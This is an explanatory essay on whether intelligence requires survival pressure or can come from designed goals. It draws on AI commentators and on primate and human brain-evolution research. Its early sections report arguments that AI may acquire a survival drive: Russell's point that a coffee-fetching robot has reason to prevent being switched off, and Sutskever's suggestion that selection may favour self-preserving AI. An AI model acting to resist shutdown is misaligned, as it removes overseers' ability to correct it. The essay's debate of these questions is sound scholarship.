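# Survival pressure and designed goals as sources of intelligence

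## Two claims about where intelligence comes from

Biologists usually explain intelligence, including the human mind, as a result of competition to survive and reproduce, just as they explain wings or eyes. Animals that could learn, remember or plan a little better than their neighbours left more descendants, and over many generations these abilities spread and grew. Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers have built other systems that play games, recognise images and answer questions, though these never had to compete for food or mates. In most recent cases, people chose an objective, which is a quantity to increase or reduce during training, and a computer adjusted the system until it scored well.

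The dispute about what follows from this involves two claims. The first is that survival pressure produced intelligence in nature. Survival pressure means the conditions in which differences in survival and reproduction determine which inherited traits spread. The second is that a different but demanding goal, such as usefulness to the people who build a system, can also produce intelligence. Many people accept both claims. Others find the first so convincing that they doubt the second, or they expect any intelligent machine to care about staying alive because every intelligent animal does.

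In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the historical claim to explain why desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable. For hundreds of millions of years, he argued, the survival of human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving, and this competition had organised large parts of the brain for the job. The chess computers also lend the second claim a little support, since they ranked among the world's top hundred players without any such ancestry, although they could do nothing except play chess.

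Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made both claims together in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American's blog network against the fear that intelligent machines will try to take over. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to gain rank and breed. They described intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection. Intelligence spread because it "improved survival and propagation of the species", and the goals of surviving and breeding are built into the nervous system as instincts, even in the simplest organisms. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so in them "intelligence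 and survival are decoupled", and people can direct the intelligence at whatever goals they set.

LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. These examples are decent evidence that an animal can be intelligent without a drive to dominate. They don't show that it can be intelligent without a drive to survive, since orangutans and elephants avoid death like any other animal. For that claim, LeCun and Zador rely entirely on ancestry, arguing that machines did not evolve by natural selection and so need no survival instinct. This rules out one way a machine could come to protect itself, but not any others there may be.

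Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, has a more detailed version. He circulated it in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* and revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. LeCun and Zador say that AI skipped natural selection, but Drexler says that AI development does involve a kind of selection and that the important difference is what it acts on. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An organism that doesn't survive long enough to breed passes nothing on, so every other trait depends on self-preservation.

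In machine learning, selection acts on parts and methods. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error (the "loss"), shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures and datasets that reliably produce useful systems. Drexler finds no level at which this process scores an individual system on its own persistence. He adds that a network that performs badly halfway through training still supplies information about how to improve it, unlike a failed organism, which contributes nothing to later generations. Publication also lets other laboratories use a good design in unrelated systems, whereas bats could not copy the wings of birds.

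Drexler concludes that current training does not by default produce a "foundational" survival drive, one that organises all other abilities as it does in animals. He grants that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that language models learn survival-minded patterns from human writing. His conclusion depends heavily on the word "foundational", because if a model protected itself in a test, he could class the behaviour as a learned pattern and keep his conclusion. He does offer a way to tell the two apart, since he expects learned patterns to change more readily with context and further training than a foundational drive would.

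### What to count as intelligence

Testing either claim requires some agreement on what "intelligence" means. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as a measure of an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition many AI researchers have since used. That breadth of ability distinguishes a person from Moravec's chess computers.

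In the same paper, Legg and Hutter set out to express the definition mathematically, and they returned to the task two years later in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). There they imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. In each one, the agent collects an expected total reward, which represents its success there. Its intelligence is the sum of those totals, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones, but an agent that does well in only a few environments scores badly. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, but it is useful here because it does not refer to bodies, ancestors or survival.

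Drexler thinks the definition is too narrow. He says that writing an insightful response to a prompt is surely intelligent behaviour, and he doubts that "achieving goals" describes it correctly. One answer is to stretch the word "goal" to include giving a good answer to someone else's question. The formal measure allows this, because success in it depends on the environment and the agent need not have any wishes of its own. His worry is still reasonable, because if "achieving goals" meant pursuing one's own ends, a system without ends of its own could not be intelligent, and the definition would settle half of the dispute before anyone looked at a case. The working definition is therefore the ability to reach goals across many environments, whoever sets the goals, and answering a question well counts as one such goal.

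Drexler also separates learning from doing in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can already do. In people the two always go together, but a developer can train an AI system and then run it with its parameters fixed. Such a system can be highly capable while learning nothing lasting from its work, and it still counts as intelligent under the working definition.

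### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of what natural selection needs. In his 1978 wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Natural Selection* quotes, there are three conditions:

- Variation: individuals within a species differ in body and behaviour.
- Heredity: offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
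- Differences in reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, at once or in later generations.

Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs. Over enough generations, long legs become normal. This counts as natural selection only because the long legs cause the wolves to raise more cubs. If lightning killed most of the short-legged wolves, long legs would also become more common, but biologists would call that drift, meaning change by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats a difference in reproductive rates alone as too weak a statement of Darwin's theory.

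A little algebra shows how small differences add up. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, and each animal carries two copies. Let p be the share of A in the population and q the share of a. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the fitness, or expected contribution of offspring, of animals that carry two copies of A, one of each, and two of a. The share of A in the next generation is then

p′ = (w₁p² + w₂pq) / (w₁p² + 2w₂pq + w₃q²)

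With fitness values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and both versions starting at 50 percent, A rises to 52.8 percent after one generation and passes 99 percent after a little over forty. If the animals with one copy of each version are the fittest, selection instead holds the population at a stable mix of both.

Survival is not a separate term in the formula and matters only to the extent that it changes the w values, which is why reproduction counts for more. The biologist Michael Menaker illustrated this for an introductory class with a fable, which *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* retells. A mighty lion rules his pride into old age, but he is sterile, so his fitness is zero. A feebler male, who mates in secret and may well die young, passes on his genes instead.

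*Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) reviews species that breed once and then die, which biologists have reported in about 5,000 of the million named animal species. In certain small marsupials of the dasyurid family, every male in a population dies at around eleven and a half months, at the end of the mating period. Testosterone triggers the process at sexual maturity. The males search for mates and copulate for long periods without eating or sleeping, while their stress hormones rise uncontrollably, their immune systems collapse and their muscles break down. Males die however often they have mated, so exhaustion alone does not explain the deaths. Selection has favoured this self-destruction because the effort produces more offspring than a second season would.

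These cases are extreme. In most long-lived animals, survival and reproduction go together because an animal that dies stops reproducing. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* (2025), a study of wild baboons, found high genetic correlations between measures of survival and measures of fertility, though it cautions that these could hide a subtle trade-off. "Survival pressure" is therefore a fair shorthand for apes and early humans. LeCun and Zador's phrase about the propagation of the species is less precise, because Lewontin's conditions concern differences between individuals within a species.

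The three conditions do not require DNA or death, so a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors could in principle meet them. Ordinary neural network training does not meet them, because it changes a single network step by step, with no population and no offspring. When Drexler speaks of selection in machine learning, he uses the word more broadly than Lewontin did.

### What a process selects for and what an agent wants

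Both claims are easy to misread as claims about motives. The human liking for sugar shows that the reason a trait evolved can differ from what motivates the people who have it. Human ancestors often ran short of food, and ripe fruit and honey supplied energy. Sweet things in nature are also rarely poisonous, as *The Human Sweet Tooth* notes. People who liked sweetness ate better and left more children, so selection favoured a liking for the taste. Newborns, who have no plans for descendants, already show that liking in their faces and in the way they suck, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025).

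Artificial sweeteners supply a sweet taste without the energy it used to signal, which *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025) describes as a nutritional decoupling. A person who buys a diet drink wants the sweetness but deliberately avoids the calories that made liking it useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* states the general rule that organisms carry out the habits selection left in them rather than working out which action would leave the most offspring.

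The example is now standard in arguments about AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "You don't get what you train for." Evolution trained for one thing and people ended up wanting another, so a system that developers train to be helpful may want something else once its circumstances change. The analogy shows that what a system wants can differ from what it was trained for, but not how large the difference will be in a neural network, whose training differs from evolution in the ways Drexler lists.

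But the gap is also a problem for LeCun and Zador, because a system trained on an objective that omits survival may still want to survive. Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry complains that it covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self, and the narrow targets of programmed systems. It is safer to call what the process rewards an "objective" and what the resulting agent pursues a "motive", and to investigate how the two are linked.

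### Four questions

The dispute divides into four questions, and each of the cases ahead, from animal brains to language models, needs reading against them.

1. Did survival pressure produce human intelligence?
2. Is survival pressure necessary for intelligence?
3. Are other goals sufficient to produce it?
4. Does intelligence obtained in some other way lack a drive to survive?

Answering yes to the question about human origins leaves the other questions open. That question is about history, and even its details are unsettled. A trait can also spread as a by-product of another trait that selection favours, and "survival" could mean finding food, escaping predators or outwitting rivals.

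A single intelligent system with no history of survival pressure would refute the claim that such pressure is necessary for intelligence. But as Drexler himself observes, every intelligent system so far either evolved or came from makers who did. Someone who believes in necessity can therefore always say that the pressure acted indirectly, on the engineers or on the people who wrote the training text. If that counts, no machine that people build could be a counterexample, and the claim becomes safe from refutation but rather empty. The claim is more useful if it means that the pressure must act on the system itself.

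No goal is sufficient by itself to produce intelligence. There must also be something that can change, a method for changing it, and an environment varied enough that narrow tricks fail. The question is whether a goal other than survival is sufficient under these conditions, and how broad the resulting abilities are. The case of most practical interest is a service goal, the objective of being useful to people.

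Experts disagree most openly about the drive to survive. LeCun and Zador expect AI to have no such drive unless someone builds it in, and Drexler expects none by default. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that even a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* opens with a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that natural selection may yet favour AI systems that put their own survival first. Drexler replies that the pessimists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs only some designs that do not. His logic is right, but we cannot infer from a safe design on paper which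 designs companies will choose to build.

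## Which animals became intelligent, and under what pressures

Every living animal descends from a long line of ancestors that survived and bred, yet most animals have tiny brains. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses a figure of about 10¹⁹ insects alive today, compared with fewer than ten million people before the invention of farming. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Insects live under survival pressure just as apes do, so that pressure alone is not enough to produce intelligence. An explanation of intelligence in nature therefore has to identify the particular pressures that gave larger brains a net advantage.

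### What a large brain costs

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the human brain accounts for about 20 percent of an adult's resting energy use. The share is about 52 percent in infants and peaks at around 66 percent during childhood. An animal with a large brain has less energy left for growth, offspring and fighting disease.

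Animals with large brains also tend to develop slowly. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primates with larger brains for their body size have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and live longer. Among carnivores, the species with larger brains produce fewer young per year. Slow growth is risky because an animal may die before it breeds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence is less valuable in very dangerous surroundings, because an animal that will probably die soon has little time to benefit from what it learns.

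A larger brain tends to spread through a species only if it leads to more offspring despite these drawbacks. Suppose a mutation enlarges the brain a little, so that the animal finds 5 percent more food but needs 8 percent more to stay alive. Unless cleverness helps the animal in some other way, the mutation will tend to disappear. For most species in most places, the drawbacks of a larger brain seem to outweigh the benefits, so selection keeps brains small.

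Primates vary unusually widely in brain size. A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 and a human's 1,300 to 1,400, as the anthropologist Alex DeCasien notes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. Body size explains much of this variation, since bigger animals have bigger brains. But some primates have much larger brains than others of the same body weight, and biologists have argued for decades about why.

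### Company or food

In 1992 the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the outer part of a mammal's brain and is responsible for much of the animal's learning, memory and flexible behaviour. Dunbar proposed that primates evolved larger brains mainly under the pressure of living with other primates, an explanation called the social brain hypothesis. Many biologists had thought that food was the main pressure, but Dunbar found no relationship between relative neocortex size and the share of fruit in the diet.

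The demands of group life grow quickly with group size. Five animals form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, and a monkey may need to know who outranks whom, who is related to whom and who will help in a fight. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022), a later defence of the hypothesis, puts less weight on group size itself. Groups protect their members from predators, but members also compete for food and want to feed, rest and travel at different times, so larger groups tend to split up. Animals that can manage dominance, form alliances and agree on a route stay together and keep that protection. Studies of several mammals link good social relationships to longer lives and more surviving young, benefits that selection could act on.

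The rival explanation is ecological. Leaves are everywhere, whereas ripe fruit appears in scattered places for short periods and often has a tough skin. A fruit-eater that remembers where the trees are and when they ripen will waste less effort, and one with a large home range has more to remember. Hard problems like these are a pressure towards intelligence. Fruit may also matter because it contains more usable energy than leaves and so can support a large brain. But the extra energy only removes an obstacle to a larger brain, and something else must make that brain useful.

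Both hypotheses describe forms of survival pressure. They differ over which problems stood between an animal and its offspring.

### Testing the two explanations

DeCasien began her own work after noticing an odd conflict between two studies. One had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other had found them in species where several males and several females mate with each other. The researchers on both sides claimed that their results fitted the social brain hypothesis, but a hypothesis that fits both results needs a more precise test.

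DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species, far more than most earlier studies. They corrected for body size and shared ancestry. Two closely related monkeys may both have large brains because their common ancestor did, so counting them as independent cases would exaggerate any pattern. After these corrections, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while neither group size nor mating system helped to predict brain size.

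Shultz and Dunbar object that DeCasien's diet data differ from other published records and use inconsistently defined categories. They also pooled 44 published analyses and found that whether brain size correlates with social behaviour or diet depends partly on how researchers measure it. Social behaviour correlates with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex, whereas diet correlates with brain size relative to the body.

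Chambers and colleagues compared the explanations directly in 83 primate species and 85 carnivores. They built statistical models from social variables, ecological variables and features of the life cycle, and scored each model on a scale that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 counts as strong evidence. For whole-brain size in primates, the best social model scored −184.2. The best ecological model, whose ecological variable was the number of kinds of food a species eats, scored −190.8. The best model overall scored −208.5 and combined this number with group size, length of pregnancy, age at weaning and lifespan. Sociality therefore matters a little here, contrary to DeCasien's result, but only a little, because a model without any social variable scored within 2 points of the best.

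Carnivores give less support to either side. Chambers and colleagues found no link between brain size and social life in them, and name home range as the most notable influence. But the link with home range was statistically significant only for the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement and may help with spatial memory. For the whole brain, the social and ecological models did about equally well, and the only significant predictor apart from body weight was the number of young per year. Bears are also hard for the social hypothesis to explain, because their lineage shows an increase in relative brain size similar to that of the dog family without the dogs' social life.

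Grabowski and colleagues think the usual statistical methods are unsuitable because they assume that a species adapts to a new way of life instantly. They used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards whatever suits the current diet and society, so a species' earlier ways of life still influence it. Across 128 primate species, more complex social life went with larger brains and a diet of leaves went with smaller ones, which supports both the social and the dietary explanations. The effect of diet may come from leaf-eaters losing brain tissue because digestion takes so much energy, rather than from fruit-eaters gaining it. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 percent of the variation left over after body size. Since body size accounts for about 80 percent of the total variation, these social and dietary factors explain roughly 6 percent of it.

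Whole-brain size is a crude measure, so *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) measured two specific regions in 31 brains from 16 primate species. The frontal pole helps people and macaques judge their own thinking and perhaps that of others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds information in mind for short periods and helps with planning. Out of 11 social and ecological variables, the best predictors of the size of both regions, besides body mass, were the distance a species travels each day, a proxy for the difficulty of foraging, and its population density, a proxy for social complexity. Density mattered more for the frontal pole, which would fit laboratory evidence of that region's role in social thinking.

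This last difference is fragile. On a common scale, the effect of density was 0.38 for the frontal pole and 0.30 for the other region, a small gap for a sample of 16 species. Removing any one of certain species made the effect on the frontal pole lose significance. The sizes of the two regions and of the whole brain were also almost perfectly correlated, and the effects of travel and density disappeared once Bouret and colleagues included whole-brain size in the calculation. The data fit a mixture of social and ecological pressures but are not yet enough to match one pressure to each region.

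### Why comparing species leaves the cause open

Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size could have several explanations. Life in groups may have favoured larger brains, or brains may have grown for some other reason, such as finding fruit, and then allowed animals to live in larger groups without constant fighting. DeCasien suggests something like this for humans: selection for technical innovation may have come first, and social life may then have used the resulting brain areas. A third factor could also drive both. Dense populations, for instance, mean more neighbours to keep track of, but also more competition for food and longer journeys to find it, as Bouret and colleagues acknowledge.

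Shultz and Dunbar tried to find the direction of cause with path analysis, which looks for the network of links that best explains the correlations among a set of variables. In their results, the neocortex predicts group size, while the rest of the brain predicts ecological traits. The method helps separate direct links from indirect ones, but the data come from living species. The link between neocortex and group size could mean that a group's size is limited by what its members' brains can handle, or that group life long ago selected for those brains. To tell cause from effect, researchers would have to change one pressure and watch brains evolve, which they can do in breeding experiments with small animals but not with the ancestors of monkeys.

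Brain size is also only an indirect measure of intelligence. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013), MacLean, Sandel and colleagues tested behaviour directly by giving two tasks to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. Six species is a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that social life explains intelligence in the broad sense of reaching goals in many environments. Social pressure could have improved social skills without improving other abilities.

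Shultz and Dunbar, however, found that in 68 primate genera, tool use, innovation and difficult kinds of foraging tend to occur in the same animals as deception, coalitions and learning from others. They conclude that primates evolved a flexible, general ability that they use both for social problems and for finding food. If they are right, there is no single answer to whether social life or foraging drove the evolution of primate intelligence, because selection for either could have improved performance on both.

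### Crows, parrots, apes and octopuses

Primates and their close relatives inherited many of the same features, so more distant animals provide a better test of what intelligence requires. The last common ancestor of people and crows lived about 300 million years ago. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom use both dates. Any abilities that crows and octopuses have beyond those of these ancestors evolved separately from ours.

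In the best-known experiment on crows, a captive bird named Betty had to get a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Without earlier training, she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. Wild crows of her species also bend plant stems when they make tools, so she may have adapted a habit to a new material instead of working out the idea herself. Among parrots, Alice Auersperg and colleagues reported in 2012 that a captive cockatoo named Figaro had bitten long splinters from a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts that were out of reach.

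Apes can prepare for a problem they do not yet face. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave bonobos and orangutans a choice of tools, only some of which would work on a device that held food. The apes then had to leave the room. More often than expected by chance, they took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later or the next morning.

In an experiment reported in 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, and let untrained octopuses watch from the next tank. The watchers later usually attacked the same colour ball as the octopuses they had watched. Octopuses also have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles.

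These animals differ in brain anatomy. Mammals have a layered neocortex, while in birds the corresponding tissue forms clusters. But Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that vertebrates and octopuses share a general plan, in which several circuits work on the same information in parallel and feed their results back to one another. They suggest that such plans can spread at first because they make a nervous system more efficient or robust, and that new mental abilities become possible only afterwards. On that account, selection need not have favoured intelligence at the start.

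The octopus is hard to reconcile with the social hypothesis in its widest form. Most octopuses live alone, grow up without parents and die after one or two years, usually after breeding once. They don't form lasting groups whose politics could have favored a large brain. Octopuses can still learn by watching one another, which suggests that their general ability to learn extends to situations they seldom meet. LeCun and Zador's example of the orangutan shows that even an ape with few social contacts can have a large brain.

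The octopus shows that flexible problem solving does not require a complex social life. It does not refute Dunbar's original claim, however, which was about differences among primates. The octopus also counts against a simple version of the argument that a large brain is worthwhile only in a long-lived animal, since it has a large brain and a short life. Perhaps fast growth and an energy-rich diet of crabs and shellfish make such a brain worthwhile, and the lack of a shell favors animals that can outwit predators. These explanations are plausible, but with only one such lineage, researchers cannot make the comparisons that primatologists make.

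All these lineages evolved under survival pressure, so they cannot show whether intelligence requires it. They do show that survival pressure can produce problem-solving ability in animals with quite different lives, whether social or solitary, long-lived or short-lived.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Adding humans to the list doesn't show that evolution produces intelligence fairly readily. Engineers have argued that it does, and that clever people should therefore be able to build human-level AI if blind evolution could produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom respond by comparing two cases. In one, evolution eventually produces beings as intelligent as humans on most planets with life, and in the other it does so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every evolved being able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, so we can't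 use that observation to work out which case we are in. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

How much damage it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Your chance of being in one of those rooms was 1 if the coin landed heads and 1 in 100 if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101.

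Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence itself also favours possibilities with more people in them. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the earlier advantage of heads and makes the two equally likely. Applied to evolution, this assumption gives enormous weight to the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence, because an easy process produces more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable, which is understandable.

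Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the evidence must come from things our existence did not depend on. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses: echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets like ours, or it evolves on all of them. Bats were not our ancestors, so our existence did not guarantee that we would find echolocation here. Finding it makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. Crows and octopuses provide the same kind of evidence. If the path from a worm's nervous system to learning, memory and tool use required extraordinary luck, we should expect to find those abilities only in our own line.

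Independent origins therefore avoid the problem only for the steps after the lineages split, because all the lineages share any earlier luck. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that an early common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor's nerves may likewise have made later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom treat the nervous system as having evolved only once, and say it could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Barron and colleagues cite evidence that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice, which would make it less likely that they arose by a fluke.

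We also can't infer from crows and octopuses how hard it is to evolve from their level of intelligence to ours. In slides on the subject, Shulman leaves open the possibility that human intelligence is a "hard step" even from the level of a chimpanzee, a crow or an octopus. Their brains may also work in ways that do not scale up, just as a chess program cannot be scaled up into a general intelligence. The lack of a second species at our level is only weak evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, and humans have already outlasted every other hominin.

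Timing offers a little evidence about the last stretch of human evolution. Shulman and Bostrom use the economist Robin Hanson's analogy of people who have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where we hear only from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, the very hard locks all take about the same time, however hard each one was, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth probably has somewhat more than a billion habitable years left after the four and a half billion already gone, which suggests only a handful of very improbable steps in our past. Such steps should also be widely spaced, so at most one is likely to fall within the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

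## Why the human brain tripled in size

Nearly all the growth that separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's took place within those six million years. Four million years ago our ancestors were australopithecines, African apes that walked upright and had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size has roughly tripled since then, while body size has grown much less. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) put the australopithecine brain at about twice the size expected for its body weight, and the human brain at more than five times the size expected for ours.

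Brain size increased unevenly. Some species of our own genus, *Homo*, had small brains, and the main increase was particularly fast between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago, according to Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*. The increase also changed how children grow. A human brain stops growing by about the age of ten, long before the body is mature, and its energy needs seem to slow the body's growth. This leaves children small, vulnerable and unproductive for years, unlike the young of other apes, as the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution*.

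Comparisons between species, like those Dunbar and DeCasien made, do little to explain why the human brain tripled in size. No other living species has a brain like ours, and whatever enlarged the brains of monkeys may not have enlarged ours.

Climate is an obvious possible cause of the increase. Will and colleagues took 166 brain-size estimates from *Homo* fossils of the last million years and reconstructed the climate at each fossil's place and date. Differences between Neanderthals, early *Homo sapiens* and older kinds of *Homo* explained 47 percent of the variation in brain size. The best climate variable across all three groups, the long-term variability of rainfall, added only about 5 percent. Brains were larger where rainfall had been stable, the opposite of what we would expect if unpredictable climates had favoured flexible minds. The fossils are too sparse to settle the question,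 and climate is only a rough guide to how hard it was to find food.

### Rival groups, mates and culture

Several explanations apply mainly to humans. One is competition between groups. If groups that cooperate well displace those that don't, selection can favour the mental abilities that collaboration needs. Another is sexual selection, or selection through differences in mating success. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes existing models of both. In Gavrilets and Vose's model of sexual selection, males compete for females, and males with larger brains can learn more effective strategies. Contests like these could in principle lead to an arms race, since every improvement in one competitor makes it harder for the others to succeed.

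Muthukrishna and colleagues favour a third explanation, cumulative culture. People learn what the previous generation knew and occasionally add to it, so a group ends up with tools and ways of preparing food that nobody could invent in one lifetime. A larger brain can store more of this knowledge. The knowledge helps feed more people, and a larger group has more knowledge to copy, so selection favours still larger brains.

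To test whether such a loop could start by itself, they built a simulation which assumes that larger brains raise the risk of death, that they can hold more useful knowledge, and that useful knowledge helps an individual to have more offspring or to avoid an early death. The simulation begins with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who have small brains and no knowledge. Each newborn inherits its parent's brain size and learning habits, with occasional mutations. It learns either from its parent or by trial and error, and may then learn more, alone or from other adults. Some individuals move to another group, and then some of the population dies. An individual with a brain of size *b* and no knowledge has a risk of death of *b*²/10,000, so a brain of size 50 carries a risk of 25 percent and one of size 100 means certain death. Knowledge reduces the risk, and reduces it more in environments where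 a small amount of knowledge is very useful. The simulation runs for 200,000 generations, which for humans would take five to six million years.

Under most conditions, the simulated species kept learning mainly by trial and error. Only a narrow range of conditions led to the runaway growth that Muthukrishna and colleagues think happened in humans. Individuals had to copy one another accurately, and trial and error had to work well enough to produce something worth copying. Reproduction also could not be limited to a few individuals. When the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but the population lost the variation it needed to switch to social learning, and extinction became more common. If that is right, extreme competition for mates would have hindered the development of human culture more than it helped.

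Researchers can also compare the simulation's correlations with those in real animals. Brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on learning from others, and 0.42 among those that relied on trial and error. In real primates, the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61. Brain size and social learning had a correlation of 0.72 in the simulation and 0.69 in primates, though the primate figure falls to 0.36 after a correction for shared ancestry. The match was worse for brain size and the length of the juvenile period, which had a correlation of 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates, but the simulation measured something closer to adolescence.

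These comparisons are encouraging but inconclusive, since other explanations also predict that large brains and large groups go together. Brain size in the simulation also has no real units, so we can't tell whether the process would produce a brain of one kilogram or five.

### A brain with an energy budget

Mauricio González-Forero, a biologist then at the University of St Andrews, wanted a model of brain-size evolution with outputs in kilograms. He and his colleague Andy Gardner published the model's main results in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), and he later extended it in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024).

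The model follows a population of females from birth. Each female's body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The energy available to her rises with her body size, and she uses it to maintain her tissues and grow more. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Energy used to grow one tissue can't be used to grow another.

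Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills, so an adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain. These skills help her to obtain energy from her surroundings, and she uses them in four kinds of challenge:

- ecological: she finds or processes food alone;
- cooperative: she and a partner do so together;
- competition between individuals: she tries to outwit one other female;
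- competition between groups: she and a partner try to outwit another pair.

A female's genes control how much of her growth energy goes to each tissue at each age. If she grows her brain early, she will have more skill later but less energy in the meantime for growing her body or producing eggs. The 2018 version searches for the growth plan that no mutant plan could beat under a given mix of challenges.

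González-Forero and Gardner tried mixtures across the whole range and found that the best fit for *Homo sapiens* was 60 percent ecological challenges, 30 percent cooperative ones, 10 percent competition between groups and no competition between individuals. With this mixture, the adult brain evolved to 1.28 kilograms, close to the 1.31 kilograms observed in women. For Neanderthals, whose brains were a little larger, the best fit was 80 percent ecological and 20 percent cooperative.

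Cooperation makes up 30 percent of the human mixture, but in the model it makes brains smaller. If your partner already knows how to dig up a tuber, you gain less from learning it yourself, and you can use the energy for something other than brain tissue. González-Forero and Gardner cite naked mole rats, which are the most specialised cooperative breeders among the mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size. Competition between groups usually has a similar effect because it also involves a partner. The human mixture contains less solitary work than the Neanderthal one, so it produces a slightly smaller brain.

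In the model, competition between individuals fails to produce human-sized brains and bodies for another reason. Under some conditions it enlarges the brain, but it leaves the body too small, because every opponent is also getting cleverer and energy becomes harder to win. When such contests are common, females may no longer benefit from growing a brain or a body at all, and they breed early instead. McElreath explains that ecological challenges differ because the problem of finding food does not evolve in response to you, whereas a rival can match your improvement.

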